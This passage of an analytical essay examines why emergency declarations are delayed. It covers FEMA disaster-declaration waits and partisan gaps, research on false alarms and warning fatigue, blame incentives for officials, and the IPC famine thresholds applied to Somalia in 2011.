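3. FEMA divides the estimated public cost by the state's population and compares the result with a fixed dollar amount, the per-person damage indicator. It also considers insurance, concentrated local damage and other recent disasters, then sends the president a recommendation.
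4. The president approves or refuses the request. He has no deadline and doesn't have to give a reason. A governor can appeal against a refusal within 30 days.

The indicator was $1.94 per resident in the year to September 2026, according to a tracker kept by the Revolving Door Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration. New Jersey has about 9.3 million people, so its threshold was about $18 million. The indicator rose to $2.01 that October, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math*. The indicator applies to Public Assistance, under which the federal government pays at least 75% of the cost of cleaning up and repairing public property. Individual Assistance, which goes to households, has no such threshold.

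### How long presidents take

In *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid*, an analysis for the Associated Press, Lieb and Wildeman (2026) calculated how long presidents since 1989 had taken to approve requests.

| President | Average wait from request to approval | Approvals that took at least a month |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush, Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama | Under two weeks | Fewer than 10% |
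| Trump, first term | About three weeks | About a quarter |
| Biden | About three weeks | About a quarter |
| Trump, second term to July 2026 | About a month and a half | 70% |

*Presidents are taking longer to approve disaster aid, AP analysis finds* (Lieb, Bates and colleagues, 2025) reported an average wait of almost 34 days in Trump's second term as of September 2025, and the wait kept growing after that. In August 2026, the Texas Tribune reported an average of nine and a half weeks, compared with about three under other administrations since 2000. The Tribune's figure, from research by Andrew Rumbach of the Urban Institute, covers final decisions, including refusals, which probably explains most of the difference between the two reports' figures for Trump's second term.

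These averages leave out the time from the disaster to the governor's request, which also varies a lot. The cases below come from the Associated Press, The Texas Tribune and the Revolving Door Project.

| Disaster | Request | Declaration | From disaster to request | From request to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas floods, 4 July 2025 | 5 July | 6 July | 1 day | 1 day |
| Mississippi tornadoes, 15 March 2025 | 1 April | 21 May | 17 days | 50 days |
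| Oregon storms, mid-March 2025 | 19 May | 22 July | About 9 weeks | 64 days |
| Michigan ice storm, late March 2025 | 16 May | 22 July | About 7 weeks | 67 days |
| Hawaii earthquake, late May 2026 | 21 July | 1 September | About 8 weeks | 42 days |
| Texas floods, mid-July 2026 | 17 July | 1 September | A few days | 46 days |

Missing information could reasonably explain much of the time before a governor requests federal aid, since inspectors may have to visit hundreds of damaged sites. Governors also have to guess whether a request is worth making. *Disaster Assistance* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that FEMA was showing states 2008–2016 approval rates for household aid. Data from 2020 to 2023 would have shown better odds at every level of damage relative to a state's means, so some governors may have hesitated over requests that a president would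 have approved. FEMA published newer figures in February 2026.

A governor can also be unwilling to ask for federal aid. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cite Mississippi, whose governor did not request it after floods in June 2021 damaged more than 500 homes and 250 public roads and buildings.

Missing information is a weaker explanation for delays after the request. It may account for some of the rise in waiting time from under two weeks to about three, which happened under presidents of both parties. People familiar with FEMA told Lieb and colleagues that its assessments had become more complex, and disasters have become more frequent. The jump since 2025 looks different because the president has mostly approved requests in batches. On 21 May 2025 he issued nine declarations, including Mississippi's after 50 days and Oklahoma's after 61. If he had been waiting for information,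 requests made at such different times would rarely have become ready on the same day. Staff cuts at FEMA may have slowed its reviews, but an overworked office would also tend to finish cases one at a time.

The delay then holds up local officials too. Walthall County, Mississippi, spent about $700,000 clearing debris after the tornado in March 2025, then stopped for more than a month. It had all the information it needed about the debris but couldn't afford to continue without a promise of repayment. It resumed work with a loan once the declaration came.

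### Fast decisions on less information

The same process can finish within a day or two. A governor can ask for an emergency declaration, which provides more limited federal help, before a hurricane makes landfall. FEMA then typically sends people and supplies and helps with evacuation. President George W. Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana on 27 August 2005, the day the governor asked and two days before Hurricane Katrina arrived. President Biden declared one in Florida on 24 September 2022, four days before Hurricane Ian arrived, and issued the major disaster declaration the day after landfall.

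Presidents act faster on a forecast than on a damage assessment, even though the forecast is much less certain. Cost and politics both favour signing an emergency declaration. It is much cheaper than a major disaster declaration, with a $5 million limit that the president can exceed if he reports to Congress, and no president wants to look idle while a hurricane approaches on television.

Texas offers a closer comparison because the same governor and president dealt with floods there in consecutive summers. The flood of July 2025 killed at least 137 people and drew heavy press coverage. Trump declared a major disaster within a day of the request, without waiting for a full assessment, which the rules allow when damage is obviously severe. After the floods of July 2026, Governor Greg Abbott estimated costs of $489.7 million, more than eight times the state's threshold. Trump approved an emergency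 declaration the next day but took 46 days to approve the major disaster declaration.

Some information was missing at first in 2026. Abbott's first request didn't include help for households, which he asked for later, and Kerr County was still counting wrecked homes on 30 July, when one of its commissioners wrote that the damage exceeded the previous year's. The missing information could excuse about the first two weeks of delay, but it can't explain the following month. Incomplete information also didn't prevent a declaration in 2025, when officials had counted less.

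### Refusals and party

In practice, FEMA's indicator used to be an almost automatic trigger. Frank (2026), in *It's three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding*, reviewed 2,500 declarations for E&E News and found that from 2007 until April 2025, presidents approved every Public Assistance request that FEMA found was above the threshold. Trump then refused one from Washington state, where FEMA had documented $34 million of damage against a threshold of $14.5 million. By March 2026 he had refused nine such requests. Six came from states with a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators, and one came from a state with a Republican governor and two Republican senators.

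By this definition, Trump also took longer over requests from Democratic-led states, an average of 80 days against 39 for Republican-led ones, and approved 23% of them against 89%. The Democratic-led sample is small, since Frank counted ten refusals, which at a 23% approval rate implies only about 13 requests. Lieb and Wildeman, who sorted states by governor alone, found a narrower gap, with approval rates of about 60% for Democrats and 80% for Republicans, but it was still wider than under any other president since 1989.

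The White House denies that politics affects these decisions and says its reviews are more thorough than any before. There is a serious argument for stricter reviews, because the legal test is whether the state can cope, and damage per resident is a poor measure of that. GAO has warned that without a fuller assessment of a state's capacity, FEMA may recommend aid for places that don't need it. Pete Gaynor, who ran FEMA in Trump's first term, told the Associated Press that declarations had become an "easy button" for states.

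The federal response to a February 2026 snowstorm offers evidence for both explanations. *Trump denies disaster aid for four Democratic-led states* (Frank, 2026) reports that in early July Trump refused requests for $227 million from New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Emails and state documents that Frank (2026) described later that month show that regional offices of FEMA and the federal weather agency had found that the states met the thresholds. FEMA disputed that New Jersey had met them, Senator Andy Kim told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

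Rhode Island appealed FEMA's denial of blizzard relief and lost. FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, wrote that winter weather was "not new to the Northeast" (Shea, 2026, *McKee calls FEMA’s denial of Rhode Island’s blizzard relief request*). A spokesperson for the governor acknowledged that the state could cover most of the $19 million from unspent funds. That supports FEMA's refusal, although the damage was about nine times the state's threshold.

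A stricter standard could explain some refusals, but not why Democratic-led states waited twice as long for an answer. In his first term, the president approved 93% of their requests, a slightly higher share than for Republican-led states, so the way those states measure damage doesn't fully explain the gap. Politics is a likelier explanation for at least part of it, though party doesn't explain why Republican-led states also waited much longer than they used to.

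Democrats on the House committee asked GAO in May 2026 to check how often presidents had followed FEMA's recommendations since 2016. An audit could also compare the date of each recommendation with the date of the decision, which would separate FEMA's review time from the president's. Outside researchers now have less data because FEMA stopped listing pending requests in its daily briefing on 30 October 2026.

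### Elections and earlier presidents

In *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, Garrett and Sobel (2002) tested for political influence on disaster declarations and relief in all 50 states from 1991 to 1999. They rated a state as most important to the president if it had many electoral votes and had split its past presidential elections evenly between the parties. After controlling for damage with private insurance claims and Red Cross aid, they found that politically important states got more declarations and that states with members on the committees that oversee FEMA got more money. They estimated that politics accounted for nearly half of all disaster relief.

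That estimate depends heavily on how well insurance claims and Red Cross aid measure need. The claims might leave out damage to uninsured homes and public roads. If the need that the two measures miss is greater in politically important states, it can be mistaken for political influence.

Reeves's *Political Disaster* (2011) covered about 900 declarations over a longer period, 1981 to 2004. He also used insurers' damage estimates, and measured how close a state's last three presidential elections had been. He estimated that a highly competitive state would receive twice as many declarations as an uncompetitive one. He found no such effect before 1988, when the Stafford Act widened the president's discretion. That timing suggests discretion matters, but Ronald Reagan left office at almost the same time, so the change of president could also explain it. The result is somewhat fragile, because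 measures based only on the most recent election generally showed no significant effect.

Reeves also estimated that a declaration gained the president more than one percentage point of a state's vote. But he told Harvard Magazine in *The Politics of Disaster* that actual need was by far the best predictor of a declaration and that politics played a role when the need was marginal.

*The Political Economy of FEMA* found that after FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security, important states still received more declarations, but states represented on oversight committees no longer had an advantage. In *Do Politics Shape Economic Recovery through Federal Disaster Assistance?*, Arora, Khaitan and Tran (2026) used the closeness of county votes to isolate the effect of aid between 2003 and 2021. They estimated that each dollar added $1.79 to $1.98 to the local economy the following year,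 so delays and refusals may cost a community more than the aid itself.

Richard Sylves and Zoltán Búzás studied governors' requests for declarations from 1953 to 2003 and reported in 2007 that a state's party politics did not significantly change its chance of approval. Reeves objected that they had no objective measure of damage. But they examined approvals and refusals directly, whereas Reeves counted declarations, as did Garrett and Sobel, and those counts depend partly on how often governors ask. Party is also different from competitiveness, since a president who wants votes may help a closely divided state whose governor belongs to the other party.

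Hardly any of this research measures delay. Langabeer (2012), in *The Influence of Politics on Federal Disaster Declaration Decision Delays*, measured it for 917 declarations between 1993 and 2009. The parties of the president and governor affected the wait, but it was shortest when a Democratic president dealt with a Republican governor, which is hard to explain as simple favouritism. Politics has probably influenced marginal declarations for decades, but there is little evidence that it slowed them much before 2025.

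### What a declaration can cost the person who makes it

Presidents can gain votes from a declaration. In other settings the official who declares mostly loses, and four kinds of loss come up repeatedly.

Fear of losing trade and tourism is the oldest reason officials are unwilling to declare an emergency. In March 1900, health officers found plague in San Francisco. California's governor, Henry Gage, feared for the state's exports and denied that the disease was there, even after a federal scientific commission confirmed the outbreak in early 1901. More than 100 people had died by 1904. Gage had laboratory evidence from the start, so this is one of the clearest cases of unwillingness on record. WHO officials had a similar worry about Ebola in West Africa in 2014.

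Officials also worry about who will pay for an evacuation. The *Times-Picayune* reported that on 27 August 2005, two days before Katrina hit, New Orleans's mayor, Ray Nagin, hesitated to make evacuation compulsory while city lawyers checked whether the city would be liable for closing hotels and other businesses. He gave the order the next morning. A congressional inquiry found that officials had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall and that the order came 19 hours before it. Two neighbouring parishes, Plaquemines and St. Charles, had ordered people out on the 27th on the same forecasts. They had fewer hotels to close, but they were also more exposed and the state's plan called for them to evacuate first, so liability may explain only part of the difference.

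A declaration can also commit a large share of a budget. In June 2025, FEMA projected that its disaster fund would run out by the end of August, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), although the White House budget director said the money would last until the end of September. MaryAnn Tierney, a former senior FEMA official, told Frank that the later refusals carried out a policy of declaring fewer disasters to spend less. A cash shortage might explain some of the slow approvals that summer, but it is a poor explanation for the longer waits of 2026, after a new budget year had begun. Budget pressure can also hold back donors, who were slow to pay for relief in Somalia in 2011 despite months of warnings.

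The last motive is reluctance to admit failure. In May 2016, India's Supreme Court ruled on three states, Bihar, Gujarat and Haryana, that had been slow to acknowledge drought. Gujarat had declared drought in some of its villages only on 1 April, about six months after the monsoon ended. The judges told the states that declaring a drought would not make them lose face. The judges were inferring this motive, and the states disputed that conditions met the test for drought, but late data did not cause the delay, because rainfall figures had been available since the autumn.

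These four factors make waiting attractive to an official who already has enough information to act, and fear of blame for a false alarm can do the same.

### Penalties for reporting an outbreak

Research on outbreak reporting comes closer to a direct test, because other countries can change the consequences of reporting without changing what a government knows. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop examined how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She compared states' ability to detect disease with their economic and political reasons to hide it, and found that both inability and unwillingness delayed reports. She concluded that better surveillance might not be enough to ensure prompt reporting while states had such strong reasons to hide outbreaks.

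*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), by Ramanan Laxminarayan, Julian Reif and Anup Malani, examines how reporting changed when its consequences for countries changed. It uses reports of meningitis to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, which gave their countries more to lose by reporting cases. Fewer countries then reported cases, especially among those that had reported relatively few before. After a large epidemic in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting rose among countries that had previously reported none.

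Surveillance is unlikely to have worsened by chance just when reporting brought penalties and improved just when it brought vaccine. But the actual number of meningitis cases also changed over these years, and the 1996 epidemic may have made doctors look harder for the disease. The study is good evidence that incentives matter, but it doesn't show what share of late reports they cause.

A government that reports a health threat quickly can also face travel restrictions. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 25 November 2021, and Britain suspended flights from the region within a day. Other countries followed. South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. The variant was already spreading elsewhere, so the restrictions could do little more than slow it. The next government to find a dangerous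 variant will remember this, and several rich countries gave it another reason to hesitate when they restricted travel after the Ebola declaration of May 2026.

The evidence so far suggests that missing information causes most of the delay before anyone recognises an event, and that unwillingness matters more afterwards. Even willing officials could not have declared an emergency during the months when Bundibugyo virus was spreading undetected. In US disasters, the information usually arrives before the wait for the president's decision begins, yet that wait has grown to more than a month. The two explanations also overlap, because an unwilling government can test less or stop publishing figures, which looks like ignorance from outside. A trigger therefore needs data that is not controlled by the official who would bear the consequences of declaring.

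## Do false alarms cost more than missed warnings?

An official who holds back for fear of a false alarm usually worries that people may ignore the next warning and that somebody may blame the official for this one. Researchers have tested the first worry fairly thoroughly, mostly with tornadoes and floods, but their results are easy to misread because two different measures have almost the same name.

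### The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate

The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions when nothing happened. Suppose a health ministry monitors 200 districts for 50 weeks, which makes 10,000 district-weeks, and outbreaks begin in 100 of them. Its detector picks up 90% of the outbreaks and gives a false alarm in 5% of the district-weeks without one.

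| | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 hits | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| No warning | 10 missed warnings | 9,405 correct silences | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false alarm rate is 495/9,900, or 5%, but the false alarm ratio is 495/585, or 85%. Quiet weeks outnumber outbreaks by 99 to 1, so a small share of them produces far more alarms than the outbreaks do. In general, if events occur on a share b of occasions, and a detector catches a share d of them and has a false alarm rate f, then

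false alarm ratio = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db].

If outbreaks were ten times rarer, the same detector would have a false alarm ratio of 98%. A high ratio is therefore normal for rare events and doesn't show that the forecasters are bad at their job.

Suppose the ministry sets a stricter threshold that cuts the false alarm rate to 1% but also cuts detection to 60%. There would then be 99 false alarms instead of 495, and 40 missed outbreaks instead of 10. The looser threshold catches 30 more outbreaks but triggers 426 more responses, 396 of them unnecessary. If each response costs $1 million, the looser threshold is worthwhile only if catching an outbreak early averts more than $14.2 million of harm. If each response is only a $10,000 meeting, that figure drops to $142,000.

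American tornado forecasters began to concentrate on reducing false alarms after a tornado killed about 160 people in 2011 in Joplin, Missouri, where some residents had stopped taking the sirens seriously. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the false alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the share of tornadoes detected fell from 75% to 58%. For every 100 tornadoes, those figures imply about 67 fewer false alarms and 17 more missed tornadoes. Some of the missed tornadoes were probably of the weakest kind, but that is still a large increase in misses to accept for a drop of three percentage points in the false alarm ratio.

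### Evidence that people stop responding

Accepting more missed warnings to reduce false alarms makes sense only if people respond better when fewer warnings are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found signs that they do. Across more than 20,000 American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, a false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more deaths, after allowing for each storm's strength and how much warning people had. However, casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis didn't account for.

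In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by phone within weeks of 17 storms or warnings and asked what they had done. They estimated that a ten-point rise in a county's false alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. Yet most people hadn't noticed the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas. Those who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. It is unclear how false alarms could deter people who hadn't noticed them. With only 17 events, some other difference between the places could explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

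That weakness is more serious in Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima's *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (2025). They compared 127 Japanese municipalities in the 2018 floods and found more deaths, injuries and property losses where the false alarm ratio was higher. But they had false alarm ratios only for whole prefectures, so the comparison depends on four values, all from the same flood.

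An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who gets the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave people temperature forecasts and advice on whether to salt a town's roads, and varied how often the advice was wrong. An InsuranceNewsNet press release, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, reports that the 354 participants showed a moderate cry wolf effect, discounting advice after false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference, but telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions. Participants risked only a poor score, so the experiment may not show what people do when their lives are at stake.

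In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track movement after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. At first people moved quickly when an alert sounded, but by late summer they moved much less. The researchers checked the phones' altitude and looked separately at people away from home, and found no sign that people had switched to sheltering underground or indoors.

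False alarms don't seem to explain the decline either, because the response faded just as much in places where recent alerts had mostly been right. It faded more where people had spent longer under alert. The researchers estimate that the alerts prevented many casualties, but that 8–15% of casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. On days when the government added a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, the response was about 50% larger than usual for that period.

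Repeated alerts may also have become less effective during the Chilean wildfires of February 2024, which killed 137 people. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 580,000 phones and found that connections in the warned areas fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alert. The first alert of the next day had no visible effect on average. This is weaker evidence of fatigue than the Ukrainian data, because many people had already left and those who stayed could see the fire themselves.

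### Why other researchers find little effect

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people online in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false alarm ratio in their county did not predict whether they had acted on tornado warnings. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because people who take shelter are the ones who notice when no tornado comes.

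In the online surveys, the margin of error runs from about 6% lower to 15% higher odds of acting for each ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio. That range excludes the 18% drop found in the phone interviews, so a lack of data doesn't explain the disagreement with Trainor and colleagues. Both analyses probably look more precise than they are, because respondents in the same county share one ratio and aren't independent cases.

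The phone interviewers also asked about one warning a few weeks old, while the online surveys relied on memories of a past tornado, which may be unreliable. Few of the southeastern counties had good warning records to compare with the bad ones. Their average false-alarm ratio was about 88%, and for nearly a third of respondents every local warning in five years had been false. Respondents estimated the ratio at 39% on average, so they could hardly have adjusted their behaviour to the actual one.

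The newest Japanese surveys also disagree. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025) reports a survey of 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo. Those who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to protect themselves in a tropical storm. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 997 people in Kyushu, in the south-west. There, people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among those who had felt pleased or relieved when a past warning proved false.

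The cry wolf effect is probably real but modest, and repetition may tire people more than inaccuracy does. That argues against sending many alerts, but it doesn't justify withholding a single warning of something deadly. All this evidence concerns the public, however. None of these researchers studied whether ministers or senior officials stop coming to emergency meetings after several unnecessary ones, and busy officials who can send deputies might well tire sooner than people who fear for their lives.

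Belief in warning fatigue can delay warnings, whatever the true size of the effect. Mackie (2016) notes in *'Deaf Ears'* that agencies may play down a threat or put off a warning because they worry that the public will tire of the message.

### What happens to officials who get it wrong

David Sencer, who ran the US Centers for Disease Control, is the best-known official to suffer for a false alarm. In early 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole country, arguing that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford agreed. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because the vaccine was causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, in roughly one in 100,000 recipients.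 No epidemic came, and Sencer lost his job in February 1977, although a new administration had just taken office and might have replaced him anyway.

The same summer, the La Soufrière volcano on the French island of Guadeloupe began throwing out steam and ash. The authorities evacuated about 73,000 people for more than three months, but the large eruption they feared never came. The first to suffer was the volcanologist Haroun Tazieff, who had said, correctly, that there was no need to evacuate. Claude Allègre, the head of his institute, had taken the threat more seriously and removed him from his post. Both men later became government ministers. Thea Hincks and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2014 and concluded that a formal case for evacuation could have been made at the time, so the decision may have been right even though the alarm was false.

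In Colombia in 1985, officials made the opposite error. In October, geologists published a map that showed the town of Armero in the path of mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz. The volcano erupted on the evening of 13 November, and the mud took more than two hours to reach the town. About 23,000 people died in and around Armero. In a 1990 reconstruction, the geologist Barry Voight concluded that the technology had worked well enough and that the cause was human error. He wrote that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm, so they waited until it was too late.

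Italian officials have faced penalties both for false alarms and for missed warnings. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around L'Aquila, the technician Giampaolo Giuliani predicted a large earthquake from radon measurements, a method that seismologists don't accept. The authorities reported him to the police for causing alarm. At the end of the month a commission of experts met in the town, and Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told a television reporter that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some of the dead had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

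In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. They were charged over a careless assessment and false reassurance, although the case is often described as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. The case may have made officials warier of staying silent. Three months after the convictions, the civil protection department passed on a warning of possible further shocks in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, and thousands of people spent a winter night outdoors. No damaging earthquake followed that night.

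More recent cases don't show whether officials face heavier consequences for false alarms or for missed warnings. After Hawaii's emergency agency sent out a false missile alert in January 2018, the employee responsible lost their job within weeks and the head of the agency resigned. PRIO's *This Is What Norwegians Think About Emergency Alerts on Mobile Phones* recounts that people in Valencia, Spain, didn't get an alert on their phones until hours after floods began in October 2024. More than 220 people died. The regional president dismissed the minister responsible for emergencies within a month and resigned himself a year later. Missed warnings seem to bring heavier penalties, including criminal trials, when many people die. But these cases are famous because something went badly wrong, and nobody has counted the missed warnings that had no consequences for officials.

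### Experiments on blame

Experiments on blame suggest that officials risk criticism for both false alarms and missed warnings. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron found in 1991 that people often judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. This gives officials a reason to stay silent, because ordering a needless evacuation is an act. But Baron and John Hershey had shown in 1988 that people rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. A decision not to warn therefore looks worse after a disaster.

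In 2011, Peter McGraw, Alexander Todorov and Howard Kunreuther asked people how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent various terrorist attacks. Blame depended on how severe and upsetting the attack was, and hardly at all on how likely it was. An official who wants to avoid blame would therefore guard against the most shocking attacks rather than the ones where precautions do the most good.

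Voters may not reward prevention at all. In 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, though the pair estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. None of these researchers asked people how much they would blame the same official for a false alarm and for a missed warning when the stakes were equal. Such an experiment would be cheap and would answer the question more directly than the famous cases do.

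### How blame moves the threshold

Suppose an official cares only about blame and thinks an event has probability p. A warning brings blame F if nothing happens, and silence brings blame M if the event occurs. The official warns when p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F/(F + M). In the earlier cost-loss example, acting minimised harm at any probability above 20%.

| Blame for a false alarm : blame for a missed warning | Official warns above |
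|---|---|
| 1 : 19 | 5% |
| 1 : 4 | 20%, the level that minimises harm |
| 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 3 : 1 | 75% |

An official who is blamed equally for false alarms and missed warnings stays silent about an outbreak with a 30% chance of being real. In that example, a response costs $1 million and averts $5 million of harm if the outbreak is real, so each silence costs the public $500,000 on average. But very heavy blame for missed warnings leads the official to issue warnings that aren't worth their cost. Most officials care about the public as well as themselves, so their thresholds probably lie somewhere between the one that minimises blame and the one that minimises harm.

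Officials will warn of an unlikely event only if the blame for a missed warning (M) is much greater than the blame for a false alarm (F). If the event has a 10% probability, a warning has a 90% chance of being wrong, so M must be more than nine times F. This may help explain why officials hesitate even though the punishments for missed warnings can be severe.

### Explaining false alarms and protecting those who warn

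The easiest remedy for a false alarm is to explain it afterwards. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about false alarms to reduce scepticism, and *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* makes a similar recommendation. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), research generally suggests that people keep responding as long as they understand the basis for a warning.

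People do seem to care why an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true and 35% described one with no good cause. In Carnation, Washington, a faulty siren falsely warned of a dam failure eight times in four years. One resident told Nautilus, a science magazine, that she would now wait and check whether an alarm was real. An explanation may repair trust after a near miss, but explanations won't help much if a siren keeps malfunctioning.

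The advice to explain false alarms is sensible but has had little testing. When Trainor and colleagues wrote in 2015, the US National Weather Service had no routine way to tell people that a tornado warning had been false, or why. An agency could test the advice by sending explanations to a random half of the counties after each false alarm, then using phone data to compare how people in the two groups respond to the next warning.

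Governments can also tell officials in advance that false alarms are acceptable. In its 2014 guidelines, Japan's Cabinet Office told local authorities to issue evacuation advisories early without worrying about false alarms. At a workshop described in *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan*, a participant recalled Japanese colleagues saying that agencies should send alerts even if they prove a "swing and miss", meaning a false alarm. However, in a 2016 experiment by Oikawa and Katada, described by Kotani and colleagues, frequent advisories made people more likely to evacuate at first, but the effect faded, and people came to treat the absence of an advisory as a sign that they were safe.

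Legal protection for people who warn in good faith would reduce F, but complete protection would go too far. If F is zero and M is not, an official who cares only about blame will warn of any event that could possibly happen. In the example, F should be a quarter of M. A law can't set blame that precisely, but it could protect officials who record their evidence and their probability estimate before they decide, whether or not they then warn.

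Such records would also help reviewers avoid judging a decision by its result. In 1976 the experts' private estimates of the chance of a swine flu epidemic seem to have ranged from 2% to 20%, but nobody gave Ford a number. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next administration, also criticised combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone. If Ford had ordered the vaccine in March but waited until the autumn to decide whether to use it, the false alarm would have cost money but would not have paralysed anyone.

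## Does a measured threshold bring an earlier declaration? The record of famine

If a rule sets a numerical threshold in advance, officials should have less to fear from a false alarm, because anyone who doubts a declaration can check the figures. Famine is a good test of whether this leads to earlier declarations, because its thresholds are unusually exact and analysts have applied them for well over a decade.

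The famine thresholds belong to the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a method that aid agencies and governments have shared since 2004. In more than 30 countries, analysts from the government, UN agencies and charities meet two to four times a year. They compare household surveys with food prices and reports of conflict, then agree on how many people in each area fall into each of five phases.

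| Phase | Name | What it means for a household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | Little or no difficulty getting food |
| 2 | Stressed | Just enough food, with little left for other needs |
| 3 | Crisis | Goes short, or eats enough only by using up what it lives on |
| 4 | Emergency | Large gaps in food; may sell nearly everything or eat next season's seed |
| 5 | Catastrophe | An extreme lack of food |

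An area's phase is the most severe one that at least 20% of its people have reached. Phase 5, called famine when it applies to an area, also requires that at least 30% of children under five are malnourished, judged by weight for height, and that at least two people in every 10,000 die each day, not counting deaths from injury.

Famine "with solid evidence" means clear data support all three thresholds, for food, malnutrition and deaths. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) explains that famine "with reasonable evidence" needs clear data on only two, but analysts must also judge that the third has probably been met. Both labels describe the same severity. A Famine Review Committee of outside experts must check any proposed famine classification. According to UN News (2024), it convenes when more than 20% of the affected people are in phase 5, so a measured threshold triggers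 the meeting, as an earthquake's magnitude does in Japan.

### A threshold that counts the dead

Surveyors usually measure the death rate by asking households who has died in the past three months. In a district of 500,000 people, the famine threshold is 100 deaths a day, or about 9,000 over those months. The normal rate of 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day would account for about 2,250 of them. If a survey just meets the threshold, roughly 6,750 extra people have therefore died before anyone analyses the results.

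Deaths also come late in a famine. De Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, in their 2026 *Lancet* comment *Rethinking current famine classification*, point to the western Netherlands in 1944, where rations fell below subsistence three months before deaths rose. They add that the threshold suits some populations badly. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, a six- or seven-fold rise in the death rate reaches it, but in Gaza, where the population is young and deaths were rare before the war, the rate would have to rise more than 20-fold.

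One suggestion is to watch birthweights, which fell by 300 grams on average during the Dutch famine when mothers went hungry in late pregnancy. That could work in a city with functioning maternity wards, but would be much harder in a displacement camp where few births are recorded.

### Somalia in 2011

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, and a UN unit for Somalia issued warnings for 11 months before the 2011 famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) gives the dates of the deaths.

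| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | The 11 months of warnings begin |
| October 2010 | Deaths start to rise above the normal level |
| November 2010 | The UN appeals for money |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET and the UN unit warn specifically of famine |
| May 2011 | Extra deaths exceed 20,000 a month |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle |
| August–September 2011 | The UN extends the declaration to more areas |

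Declarations were delayed in many places because the death rate had not reached the famine threshold. Of the 16 populations surveyed in southern Somalia that July, 11 had malnutrition above the famine threshold, but only five had death rates above theirs. In Bay region, the death rate among households that both farm and herd was 1.1 per 10,000 a day in the July survey and 2.2 in the August survey, and the UN declared famine there in September.

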